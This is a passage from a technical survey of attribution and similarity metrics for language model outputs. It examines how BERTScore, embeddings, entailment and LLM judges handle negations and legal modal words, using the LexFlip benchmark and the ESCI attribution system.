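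BERTScore, the token-matching option in MExGen, might be expected to catch small edits. Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, tested it by editing reports on spine MRI scans:

| Edit to the report | Change in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Superficial changes to structure | −11.5% |
| Paraphrase | −6.6% |
| Reversed negation | −6.6% |
| Different medical term | −5.5% |
| Wrong vertebral level | −5.3% |

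The score fell less for a report that put the problem at the wrong level of the spine than for one with a harmless change of layout. The paraphrase result is less certain, because one of the substitutions replaced "disc bulge" with "disc protrusion". Radiologists usually treat a protrusion as a kind of herniation, and the researchers count swapping "herniation" and "bulge" as an error.

### What happens to the attribution scores

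The following example uses the tumour pair as an illustration and does not measure any system. A patient's record contains the phrase "no evidence of tumour", and the program treats "no" and "evidence of tumour" as two features. The model repeats whatever the record states about tumours, so the reference answer is "No evidence of tumour". Without "no", the model writes "Evidence of tumour", which has a similarity of 0.96 to the reference answer on the medical model. With "no" alone, or with neither feature, it writes something unrelated, for which the example assumes a similarity of 0.2.

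Each feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

$$\phi_{\text{no}}=\tfrac12(0.2-0.2)+\tfrac12(1-0.96)=0.02$$

$$\phi_{\text{evidence of tumour}}=\tfrac12(0.96-0.2)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.78$$

The scores add up to 0.80, as the efficiency axiom requires, but the word that determines whether the text reports signs of cancer gets 2.5% of the credit.

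The assumed similarity of 0.2 for an unrelated answer affects only the score for "evidence of tumour". The score for "no" is always half the difference between 1 and the reversed answer's similarity. On the medical model, 0.7 might be more realistic than 0.2, in which case "evidence of tumour" would score 0.28 instead of 0.78 and "no" would still score 0.02.

Other value functions divide the credit differently:

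| Value function | "No" | "Evidence of tumour" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, medical model | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Similarity, mpnet | 0.065 | 0.735 |
| Similarity, MiniLM | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 1 for the correct finding, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 for the correct finding, −1 for the opposite, otherwise 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the score drops to 0 whenever either feature is missing, each feature gets one half, as in the malaria example. The score in the last row also penalizes the opposite finding. "Evidence of tumour" lowers that score by 1 when it is added first and raises it by 1 when it is added second, so its attribution is 0. All five rows describe the same model giving the same answers, so someone has to decide how bad a reversed finding is compared with an unrelated answer.

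As with TokenSHAP's word counts, a word that affects only style can outscore "no". If deleting such a word changes "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" in the output, the similarity falls by 0.12 on the medical model and 0.41 on MiniLM, compared with 0.04 and 0.20 for deleting "no". A user who checks the noise floor might discard the score for "no" as random variation, even though deleting it reversed the answer. In a full-page summary, deleting "no" would probably lower the similarity by less than 0.04, because most of the text would stay the same.

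For a single finding, the simplest remedy is to sort each answer into categories, such as tumour present, absent or not mentioned, as Spaanderman and colleagues do. This allows for paraphrase but, like comparing only disease names, ignores the rest of the answer. *RadSEM* (2026) describes a method for whole reports. A language model breaks the two reports being compared into separate clinical statements and matches them, giving no credit to a pair such as "effusion" and "no effusion".

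Asking a language model for an overall similarity rating is less promising. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rated the similarity of pairs of reports out of 10. Even the best model tended to give too high a rating to pairs that differed by a single negation. Larger models may do better.

None of these studies measured how similarity-based attribution responds when an edit to a clinical record reverses the generated answer. The closest is *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025), which includes an attribution analysis of a model that matches chest X-rays with text. Before retraining, the model's embeddings of statements reporting an effusion overlapped with those of statements ruling one out. Retraining on opposed statements separated them more clearly. That model doesn't generate text, so the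 study cannot show how often llmSHAP or ConceptX would score "no" too low. A direct test would delete the negation from a set of real records, have clinicians confirm which answers had reversed, and check where "no" ranked in those cases. ConceptX would first have to be modified to treat "no" as a feature, because the standard version never scores it.

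## When "must" becomes "may": the LexFlip test

Embeddings often give a medical finding and its opposite a high similarity, and legal text has a similar problem. If a statute says an insurer "may" pay a claim instead of "must", the insurer can refuse. LexFlip, a test from September 2026, measures how much automatic scores of meaning change when one such word in a statute changes. It was designed to test tools that check plain-language versions of legal texts. Those tools include embeddings, BERTScore and entailment, which attribution methods also use as value functions.

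### Legal meaning

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) argues that a text can keep its ordinary meaning and still lose its legal meaning. It defines legal meaning by how well a text conveys "the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law". Mistakes can be expensive, as when a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares.

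The main example is "automobile" and "vehicle", which most people use interchangeably. In Quebec law, a vehicle can also run on human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Québec Official Publisher's *Automobile Insurance Act* (2024) defines an automobile as a vehicle that runs on "any power other than muscular force", is suited to public highways and does not run on rails, which also excludes trams. If a summary of an insurance policy replaced "automobile" with "vehicle", a reader could think the policy covered accidents caused by bicycles.

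Tolerating paraphrase is therefore riskier in law than in everyday text. An embedding model learns which words are interchangeable mostly from general text, so it will probably treat "automobile" and "vehicle" as nearly equivalent in a contract too.

To measure legal meaning, Beauchemin and colleagues built a dataset called FrJUDGE. They took 297 clauses from Quebec's home and car insurance forms and had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite them in simpler French. Five law students then rated how well each new version preserved the legal meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10:

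1. The student chose a range: 7 to 10 for an accurate version, 2 to 6 for an imprecise one, or 1 for one that was clearly wrong.
2. Starting from the top of that range, the student took off one point for each legal error, such as an invented fact, an omission, an inconsistent term or a contradiction of the original.

These rules are more lenient about synonyms than the bicycle example suggests. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout is not a consistency error, but alternating between the two words is.

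The researchers then trained a French language model, JUDGEBERT, to predict the students' average ratings. They also ran two basic checks on it and on seven existing metrics. A sentence paired with itself should score 100%, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one should score 0%. BERTScore passed the first check, but none of the existing metrics passed the second. JUDGEBERT passed both only after the researchers added identical and unrelated pairs to its training data.

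### How LexFlip separates words from law

Baral (2026), in *LEXFLIP*, objects that these checks do not show whether a metric measures legal meaning. Identical sentences have the same words and the same meaning, and unrelated sentences differ in both, so a program that only counted shared words would do well on both checks. Beauchemin and colleagues even chose their unrelated pairs for sharing few words.

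LexFlip pairs sentences that have almost the same words but different legal meanings. Baral made one small edit to each of a set of sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code, which produced 373 pairs. The edits in 310 of these pairs fall into six types. More than half of all the edits swap *doit* (must) and *peut* (may). Others swap the insurer and the insured, remove a negation, multiply an amount by ten, change "all" to "some", or swap "before" and "after". The remaining 63 pairs, whose effect on the law is less certain, mostly swap "and" and "or". A grammar check removed edits that read badly, because a metric could have detected them by their clumsiness.

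The usual way to measure the overlap between two sentences is the token Jaccard index. With $A$ and $B$ for the sets of different tokens in the two sentences:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a sentence has 28 different words and the edit replaces one of them. The two versions share 27 words and have 29 different words between them, so $J=27/29=0.93$. This is also the average for LexFlip, and no pair is below 0.75.

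No lawyer checked the edits. Baral labelled them by definition, on the grounds that replacing "must" with "may" always changes the law. Quebec's rules for reading statutes support this for the modality edits. Under section 51 of Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Interpretation Act* (2016), an obligation is "imperative" where a statute uses "shall" or "must", and an action is optional where it uses "may". The French text, Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Loi d’interprétation* (2022), makes the same distinction between *doit* and *peut*.

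Some LexFlip pairs have the wrong label if the set includes prohibitions. In French, *nul ne peut stationner ici* and *nul ne doit stationner ici* both forbid parking, so swapping the verbs in a prohibition changes little or nothing. Traffic laws contain many prohibitions, and the LexFlip paper does not state whether the set leaves them out.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), another benchmark, handles labels more carefully. It compared each edit with statutory language, filtered the edits automatically, and then had experts review their legal relevance and the strength of the contradiction. Baral acknowledges that even a small expert study would strengthen LexFlip.

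### The margin fraction

Metrics use their scales differently. One embedding model may give unrelated sentences a similarity of 0.2 and another may give them 0.6, so a drop of 0.05 means more on the second model. LexFlip therefore compares each drop with the range that the metric actually uses. Let $m$ be the metric, $s$ the original sentence, $s'$ the edited one and $u$ an unrelated sentence from the same statutes:

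$$\text{margin}=\frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

The margin is 0 if the metric scores the edited sentence like an exact copy, and 1 if it scores it like an unrelated sentence. One version of BERTScore, which uses the French language model CamemBERTv2, averaged 1.000 for identical pairs, 0.982 for edited pairs and 0.193 for unrelated ones:

$$\frac{1.000-0.982}{1.000-0.193}=\frac{0.018}{0.807}=0.022$$

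The edit changed the law but cost the sentence only 2.2% of the available range.

The right target may be a margin below 1. "The insurer may pay" is closer in meaning to "The insurer must pay" than a rule about headlights is, so a reasonable scale could place it between the two. How low it should score depends on the use, as does the choice between penalizing a reversed medical finding and giving it no credit. But 2.2% is too little for almost any legal use.

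### Similarity scores barely move

Baral tested 13 scorers, including four embedding models and three versions of BERTScore. The table shows eight of the 13, with every score rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, lower of both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Entailment, edited to original | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
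| Entailment, original to edited | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Prompted judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE (embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 |

The seven embedding and BERTScore metrics had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. Token Jaccard, which only counts words, had a margin of 0.079, at least twice that of any of the seven.

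BERTScore's low margin follows from how it works. A language model computes an embedding for every token, taking the surrounding words into account. The program then finds the most similar token in the other sentence for each token and averages these similarities. For a sentence $x$ compared with a sentence $y$:

$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i\in x}\max_{j\in y}\cos(x_i,y_j)$$

Swapping the two sentences gives a second average, $P$, and the usual final score is $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose 19 of the 20 tokens in a clause match perfectly and "must" matches "may" at 0.8. Both averages are then $(19+0.8)/20=0.99$. In practice, changing one word also slightly changes the embeddings of its neighbours, but every token still counts equally, whether it is "the" or "must".

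All seven metrics ranked the identical sentence above the edited one in every pair. This is a weak result, because almost any change to a sentence lowers its similarity to the original. Attribution depends on the size of the drop, which becomes the score.

Baral tested only French-capable models on French sentences. The margins may differ for English and for the embedding models in llmSHAP or ConceptX, although the similarity scores for "no evidence of tumour" suggest that English models have the same weakness.

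### Which edits have the least effect

The table gives the margin for each kind of edit, averaged over all 13 scorers:

| Edit | Pairs | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Remove *ne … pas* (not) | 21 | 0.333 |
| Swap *avant* (before) and *après* (after) | 9 | 0.272 |
| Multiply an amount by ten | 21 | 0.256 |
| Change *doit* (must) to *peut* (may) | 82 | 0.241 |
| Change *peut* (may) to *doit* (must) | 111 | 0.167 |
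| Change *tous les* (all) to *certains* (some) | 42 | 0.153 |
| Swap *et* (and) and *ou* (or) | 53 | 0.069 |
| Swap *assureur* (insurer) and *assuré* (insured) | 14 | 0.035 |

These averages mostly reflect the three entailment scores and the prompted judge, which together account for almost nine tenths of the total margin across all edits. The other nine scorers add little to any row.

The lowest row is the most worrying, because swapping the insurer and the insured changes who has to pay, yet the average margin is only 0.035. That adds up to 0.455 across the 13 scorers, so the entailment scores and the judge would average only 0.11 even if the other nine had margins of zero. A method that detects a missing "not" can therefore still miss an error about who owes the money. This may be partly because the French words differ only in their endings. The exact figure is uncertain because there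 are only 14 pairs.

The low margin for "and" and "or" is harder to judge. Changing "and" to "or" in a lease can make eviction much easier. But "cars and trucks need a licence" and "cars or trucks need a licence" impose the same rule, so a small drop is sometimes correct.

### Entailment as a test of legal meaning

The entailment scores come from a classifier called mDeBERTa-XNLI, and their direction matters. An insurer that must pay is also allowed to pay, so the classifier could reasonably accept that "must" entails "may", but "may" does not entail "must". Testing only from the original to the edited sentence could therefore miss a change from "must" to "may", and testing only in the opposite direction could miss a change from "may" to "must". Taking the lower of the two scores catches both, which helps explain why the margin rises from 0.424 and 0.473 for single directions to 0.670 for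 the combination.

This score would fail the identical-pair check. A sentence follows from itself, but the classifier gave identical pairs an average entailment of only 0.780, and only 1.3% of them reached the required 0.99. Baral concludes that the usual check would have excluded the metric that responds best to legal changes, and recommends reporting the check without using it to reject metrics. That is reasonable for comparing averages, but less so for single sentences, because in 6.7% of the pairs the edited sentence did not score below the identical one.

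There is also reason to doubt that 0.670 measures sensitivity to law. Entailment classifiers learn from examples that contain many negations, antonyms and contrasts such as "all" and "some". LexFlip's edits look similar, so the classifier may be responding to a familiar pattern and may do worse on legal changes that take a less familiar form. Baral raises this point too.

LexFlip also lacks a control set of harmless paraphrases. A classifier that reacted strongly to every change of wording would get a high margin too, even though it had no tolerance for paraphrase. Hoche and colleagues' entailment classifiers did give low scores to correct answers that differed greatly in length. Without a control, we know that two-way entailment falls when the law changes, but not how much it falls when only the wording changes. Baral proposes adding this comparison to the next version of the test.

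Earlier work offers some support for entailment. Baral cites a 2023 study by Chen and Eger, which found that similarity-based metrics handle edits that change the meaning poorly and that entailment-based metrics avoid much of this weakness. Baral knows of no earlier test that covered legal force.

### A language model as the judge

A language model can also rate the pairs. Baral gave DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model a reconstruction of the law students' rating rules and had it rate each pair five times. It gave identical pairs an average of 10.00 out of 10 and unrelated pairs 1.06, so it did almost perfectly on the two older checks. But it gave the edited clauses 6.69, close to the range the students used for accurate versions.

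The rating rules explain part of this. They take off one point per error, and a reversed duty is a single error, so a version that keeps everything else can still get a high rating. When Baral compared prompts for the same model, the margin was 0.421 with the students' rules and 0.687 with a simple instruction that left out the list of error types. Repeating the ratings changed the margin by only 0.002, so the difference came from the prompt. With the simple instruction, the judge slightly outperformed two-way entailment, although its headline margin of 0.370 makes it look much weaker. Anyone who uses a language model as a value function should therefore test the prompt as well as the model.

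The judge scored the identical pair higher in 86.3% of cases. Identical pairs averaged 10.00, the top of the scale, so nearly all the remaining edited clauses must also have scored 10. The judge apparently missed the change in about one clause in seven.

The judge also rated the two modality edits differently, with an average of 4.72 when "may" replaced "must" and 8.02 when "must" replaced "may". Baral takes this to mean that the judge responds to how serious a change is rather than to whether the law is the same. An insured person who reads that they must do something optional has still been misinformed, even if losing a duty may well seem worse than gaining one. French prohibitions may also explain the gap. If many of the sentences with *peut* are prohibitions, changing the verb to *doit* hardly affects them, and a high rating would be correct. Analyzing the prohibitions separately would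 settle this.

### Length predicts the students' ratings better than similarity does

Baral also compared the scorers with the law students' ratings in FrJUDGE. The table shows the average correlation over ten random test sets of 89 clauses, next to the margin from LexFlip:

| Scorer | Correlation with ratings | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
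| BERTScore, FlauBERT | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| LaBSE (embeddings) | 0.409 | 0.039 |
| Entailment, lower of both directions | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Token Jaccard | 0.303 | 0.079 |
| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 0.291 | 0.022 |

The difference in length between the original and the simplified clause predicted the ratings better than any embedding, BERTScore or entailment metric, but it had the lowest margin of all. A program that used only length would rate "must" and "may" as practically the same, yet look like a good measure of legal meaning when compared with the ratings.

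The rating rules probably explain this too. Omissions were the most common error, and each one lowered the rating by a point. Omissions also usually shorten a clause, and the average sentence length fell from 18.8 words to 14.2 in the simplified versions. The ratings therefore partly measure how much text GPT-4 Turbo removed.

The students also disagreed widely. They gave the same rating only 26% of the time, and for 63% of the clauses the highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart. Three students averaged 7.61 and the other two 4.34. The original paper reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means chance agreement. It used a version of alpha that counts a 9 and a 10 as no closer than a 1 and a 10. A version that accounts for the order of the ratings gives 0.325, which is still low.

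Beauchemin and colleagues say this reflects how lawyers interpret texts, and note that the students saw each clause without the rest of the contract. That may be true, but an average of 6 could then mean either that everyone found a clause slightly imprecise or that three students accepted it and two rejected it. A lawyer using a metric that predicts the average cannot tell which.

The ratings also limit how well a metric can do, and Baral estimates that limit at a correlation of about 0.90. One student's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.597. The judge's higher correlation of 0.755 does not make it better than a law student, because an average is easier to predict than one person's opinion.

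JUDGEBERT's correlation was 0.74 in its developers' tests, not far above what length alone achieved in Baral's tests. It rose to 0.97 when the developers added identical and unrelated pairs to both the training and the test data. BERTScore, which they did not retrain, rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the same expanded test data, so most of the increase comes from adding these easy pairs. LexFlip's published results do not include JUDGEBERT, so we don't know whether it responds to a change from "must" to "may".

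Across the 13 scorers, the rank correlation between agreement with the students and the LexFlip margin was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.75. This interval is too wide to show whether the two are related, so a metric's good correlation with human ratings is no reason to assume that it will detect a reversed duty.

### What this implies for attribution scores

Baral did not run any attribution method, so what follows is an inference from the LexFlip results.

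Suppose a statute contains the sentence "The insurer must pay the indemnity within 60 days", and a model repeats it in its answer, $s$. An attribution program replaces "must" with "may" in the input, and the model's answer changes in the same way, to $s'$. The leave-one-out score for "must" is the drop in similarity, $m(s,s)-m(s,s')$. If removing another feature, such as the whole sentence, produced an irrelevant answer, $u$, that feature would score $m(s,s)-m(s,u)$. The ratio of the two scores is the margin fraction.

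With the embeddings and BERTScore versions in LexFlip, "must", which made the clause a duty, would therefore get about 2% to 4% of the score given to a feature whose removal makes the answer irrelevant. With two-way entailment, it would get about 67%. Using Shapley values could halve the score for "must", as happened to "no" in the tumour example, because the word has no effect until the rest of the clause is present.

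These metrics drop by about 0.02 to 0.03 in absolute terms, which may be too small to distinguish from noise. The drop would probably be even smaller in a long summary.

The inference holds only if the model's answer depends on the input. A model trained on the statute might write "must" regardless of the input, in which case a score near zero would be correct. The program might also delete "must" instead of replacing it, and the model might then fill the gap with the same word. LexFlip also does not cover one- or two-word answers. If a lawyer asks whether the insurer has to pay and the answer changes from "yes" to "no", the similarity could fall by much more or much less than 0.02.

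Re-scoring can also give "must" a low score if it averages over a long answer. Entailment would probably help detect a change from "must" to "may", but would help much less when the insurer and the insured are swapped. For a clause like this one, an attribution program could instead extract a few facts from each answer, such as who has to act, whether the action is compulsory, how much is due and by when, and count how many of them changed. Replacing "must" with "may" would then change one fact out of four, and so would swapping the insurer and the insured.

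## Scoring by entailment: an attribution system for closed models

In the LexFlip test, entailment scores changed far more than embedding scores when one word changed a legal duty. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) describes ESCI, an attribution system that uses entailment as its main test. The user picks one sentence of a model's answer, and ESCI scores each sentence of the prompt by its influence on that sentence. ESCI works from text alone, so it suits closed models. After training, it makes no further calls to the model it explains, whereas ConceptX, which also lets users choose a target, calls the model many times for every explanation.

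### How ESCI learns which sentences matter

ESCI consists of two small networks. The surrogate learns which prompts and answers belong together, and the interpreter uses what the surrogate has learned to select prompt sentences. Training goes like this:

1. The researchers collect 20,000 prompts with the target model's answers. A program splits them into sentences and computes an embedding for each one with mpnet.
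2. The surrogate reads the embeddings of a prompt and an answer and returns one number, called the energy. A low energy means that the two fit together.
3. The surrogate trains on true pairs and wrong pairs until the true ones have lower energies.
4. The interpreter reads a prompt, an answer and the user's choice of answer sentence, and gives each prompt sentence a weight between 0 and 1. It trains on the surrogate's energies.
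5. Every few rounds, the target model answers some prompts that contain only the selected sentences, and the surrogate trains on those answers too.

Step 3 is an example of contrastive training. With $E$ for the energy, $(x,y)$ for a true pair, $(x',y')$ for the wrong pairs and $\tau$ for a constant (0.1 in the experiments), the quantity to minimize is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}+\sum e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

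Suppose the true pair has an energy of 0.1 and the only wrong pair has an energy of 0.3. The fraction is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A wider gap would bring the fraction closer to 1 and the loss closer to 0.

Some wrong pairs combine a prompt with an answer to it from a human or an older model, which teaches the surrogate the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an answer to a different prompt, which teaches it which sentences go together. Rezaee and colleagues gave the second kind 90% of the weight. They then tested the surrogate on 500 answer sentences, each with its true source in the prompt and a distractor on the same topic. The true source had the lower energy in 95.4% of cases. For a surrogate that had learned only style, the figure was 57.2%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

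The surrogate therefore does more than match topics. But none of the wrong pairs matched a sentence with one of opposite meaning, and mpnet gives "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" a similarity of 0.87. It is unclear whether ESCI can tell such sentences apart.

For step 4, let $x_S$ be the prompt weighted by the interpreter's selection, $x_R$ the rest of the prompt, $y_T$ the chosen answer sentence and $m_i$ the weight of prompt sentence $i$. The interpreter minimizes

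$$E(x_S,y_T)-E(x_R,y_T)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

The selected sentences should fit the chosen answer sentence, and the rest should not. The last term is a small penalty that discourages the interpreter from selecting everything.

Training took about 30 hours on two graphics cards. A sentence-level version of LIME, the main competitor, needs up to 1,000 model calls per prompt, and at that maximum it would match ESCI's 20,000 calls after 20 prompts. However, each trained system covers only one model and one kind of task. It also reads at most 20 or 24 prompt sentences, depending on the dataset, and cuts off the rest, so a 100-sentence hospital record would not fit.

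### Medical and legal questions without medical or legal results

The target models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini. One dataset, HC3, contains questions from Reddit and from medicine, finance and law. Rezaee and colleagues do not report separate results for medicine or law. Every HC3 question they print asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old, as questions in the Reddit part usually do.

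On HC3, they compared ESCI's scores for GPT-4o mini with the scores that five language models gave when asked which prompt sentences mattered. ESCI's top sentence matched 64% to 75% of the time, where a match meant that the other model gave that sentence its highest or second-highest score. This test is lenient, because any choice matches on a two-sentence prompt, and a random choice matches two thirds of the time on a three-sentence prompt with different scores. Most of the printed examples have two to four sentences, so these percentages may not be much better than chance. They also measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

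### Keep the sentences, then remove them

The faithfulness test used WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies with their fact boxes. A program turned each box into statements such as "The birth date is 28 march 1969", and the model wrote a paragraph from those statements alone. For one sentence of that paragraph, the test has three steps:

1. The model writes a new paragraph from only the statements that ESCI selected.
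2. It writes another from all the other statements.
3. A scorer measures how well each new paragraph preserves the chosen sentence.

Rezaee and colleagues subtract the second score from the first and call the difference the faithfulness gap. A large gap means that the selected statements were enough to reproduce the sentence and the others were not.

They used three scorers. The entailment score, which they call their "gold standard", estimates whether the chosen sentence follows from the new paragraph. The cosine score compares the chosen sentence with each sentence of the new paragraph, again using mpnet, and keeps the highest similarity. This avoids the dilution caused by embedding a whole text at once. The third scorer recomputes the chosen sentence's log-probability and rescales it so that 1 corresponds to the full prompt and 0 to an empty one.

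| How the statements were chosen | Llama, entailment | Llama, cosine | Llama, re-scoring | Gemma, entailment | Gemma, cosine | Gemma, re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.204 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.247 | 0.725 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash picks them | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 | 0.240 | 0.037 | 0.225 |
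| The model picks its own | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 | 0.289 | −0.065 | 0.014 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.152 | −0.130 |

ESCI has a positive gap everywhere, which is respectable for a system that makes no calls when it explains an answer. On Llama, its entailment gap was not far behind those of two methods that need much more access, leave-one-out (0.123) and a version of LIME that uses token probabilities (0.149). But Rezaee and colleagues' claim that ESCI beats the models' own explanations is wrong for Gemma under entailment, where Gemma's own explanations had the largest gap in the table.

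The entailment and cosine scores differ most for string matching, which selects the statements that share names, dates and other content words with the chosen sentence. On Llama, ESCI leads string matching by 0.108 to 0.060 under entailment, but string matching leads by 0.240 to 0.023 under cosine. Rezaee and colleagues explain the cosine result by shared words. That is probably part of the explanation, but in this task shared names and dates are also good evidence of where a sentence came from. Rezaee and colleagues also use string matching as an approximate ground truth for WikiBio. If it is close to the truth, entailment may be the inaccurate scorer, because it ranks string matching below ESCI on both models.

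The published figures also show the same gaps between models for ESCI, string matching, LIME and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each, the entailment score is exactly 0.180 higher on Gemma than on Llama with the selected statements kept, and exactly 0.060 higher with them removed. Separate experiments on two models are very unlikely to produce differences that match to three decimal places in all four cases. Rezaee and colleagues do not comment on this, and small differences in the table deserve little weight until someone repeats the experiment.

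### What happens when a statement disappears

After the program removed the string-matched statements, Llama's re-scoring value for the chosen sentence fell to 0.197, but the entailment score was still 0.542. Llama was instructed to use only the statements provided, so many of the new paragraphs should have omitted the missing facts. Rezaee and colleagues say that models can fill such gaps from memory. The entailment score may also have stayed high because of its formula.

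An entailment classifier produces three raw scores, called logits, for entailment, neutral and contradiction. Programs normally convert them into three probabilities that add up to 1. Rezaee and colleagues leave out the neutral class:

$$\text{score}=\frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}+e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

This score depends only on the difference between the entailment and contradiction logits. When a text does not mention a statement, both logits should be far below the neutral one, and their difference may mean very little, but the formula still turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

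Suppose a discharge note says "Stop taking ibuprofen." An attribution program removes a sentence from the patient's record, and the model writes a new note. The logits in this table are invented:

| New note | Entailment logit | Neutral logit | Contradiction logit | Entailment probability, three classes | Score without neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to stop ibuprofen | 5 | 0 | −3 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
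| Does not mention ibuprofen, version A | −1 | 5 | −3 | 0.002 | 0.881 |
| Does not mention ibuprofen, version B | −3 | 5 | −1 | 0.000 | 0.119 |
| Says to continue ibuprofen | −3 | 0 | 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Versions A and B both omit the instruction. With the original note scored at 1, the removed sentence would get an influence score of 0.12 if the model wrote version A and 0.88 if it wrote version B. The difference could come from unrelated wording elsewhere in the note.

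Arbitrary scores of this kind could average near 0.5, roughly where the WikiBio scores after removal lie. A mixture of clear successes and clear failures would have the same average, so this is only a suspicion. Counting how many pairs the classifier labeled neutral would show which explanation is correct.

An omission can do as much harm as a false statement. A patient whose note does not mention ibuprofen may keep taking it, and a client whose contract summary leaves out an automatic renewal may have to pay for another year. *WHBench* (2026), a test of answers about women's health, counts both unsafe omissions and unsafe statements as harm. By that measure, the share of harmful answers ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

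The formula comes from a different task, finding false statements. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method that does this by comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt, and its entailment version also ignores the neutral class. In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) defend ignoring it for long answers, where a neutral result usually means that two passages are about different things. In attribution, however, a neutral result often means that the statement has disappeared, which is the effect the program is meant to measure.

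Even in their own task, Luo and colleagues could not ignore neutral sentences, which made up 40–70% of the sentences in the generated answers. Their system skips some of them and splits others into single facts. Without this step, the correlation between its uncertainty scores and the factual accuracy of biographies by GPT-4.1-mini weakened from −0.708 to −0.512. Giving the skipped sentences a fixed score of 0.5 did little better, at −0.540.

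The simplest fix is to use the three-class probability of entailment, which gives both versions of the silent note a score near 0. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes another option, subtracting the probability of contradiction from that of entailment. The four notes would then score 0.99, 0.00, 0.00 and −0.99, so a reversed instruction would score lower than a missing one. Either formula needs the logits in the right order, and *StepGap* (2026) warns that the order varies between versions of a classifier. Its remedy is to check the order first with a pair whose answer is known.

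Sentences that state several facts are harder to score. In one WikiBio example, Llama wrote a sentence that gave the baseball player Craig Paquette's first team, debut date (June 1, 1992), position and throwing hand. If a new paragraph leaves out only the throwing hand, it no longer entails that sentence. *CLATTER* (2025) describes a procedure that splits a claim into parts and checks each one separately. An attribution program could use the share of parts that the new paragraph still entails, which would be three out of four here.

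The same sentence raises another difficulty because Llama got the debut year wrong, which the fact box gives as 1993. If Llama writes the correct year when it works from the selected statements, the new paragraph will contradict the chosen sentence, and ESCI will get a low score even if it selected exactly the right statements.

### Grouping answers by meaning

All of these scores compare one new answer with one chosen sentence, although a model may answer differently each time. Kuhn and colleagues' 2023 method, semantic entropy, works with groups of answers instead. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a program groups the answers by two-way entailment. In the simple version that *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives, the entropy depends only on the share of answers $p_c$ in each group $c$:

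$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

If six of ten answers name hepatitis, three name gallstones and one names something else, the entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms. If all ten name the same disease, the entropy is 0, even if they are all wrong.

The groups could also be used for attribution, with the value of a coalition defined as the share of its answers that fall in the same group as the reference answer. If that share were 0.6 for the full list of symptoms and 0.2 without "yellow skin", the leave-one-out score would be 0.4. Neither paraphrases nor omissions with a high two-class score would affect this score. However, with ten answers on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, so even a difference of 0.4 would be barely distinguishable from chance. Answers that omit a finding and answers that reverse it would also both count as 0.

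No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this share to attribute the content of an answer. The closest is *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026). Its method, ShaQ, uses the groups to compute Shapley values, but these measure how much each ambiguous phrase in the prompt contributes to the uncertainty of the answer. One language model finds the ambiguous phrases and another writes possible meanings for each. A third answers the prompt under every combination of meanings, and a fourth sorts all the answers into one common set of groups. The value of a set of phrases is the average fall in entropy from clarifying them.

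Take the question "Can she have it with her tablets?" Suppose "it" is equally likely to mean paracetamol or ibuprofen, "her tablets" is equally likely to mean vitamin D or warfarin, and the model answers "no" only for ibuprofen with warfarin. One answer in four is then "no", which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits (using logarithms to base 2). Clarifying either phrase alone lowers the average to 0.50, and clarifying both lowers it to 0. The Shapley value of each phrase is

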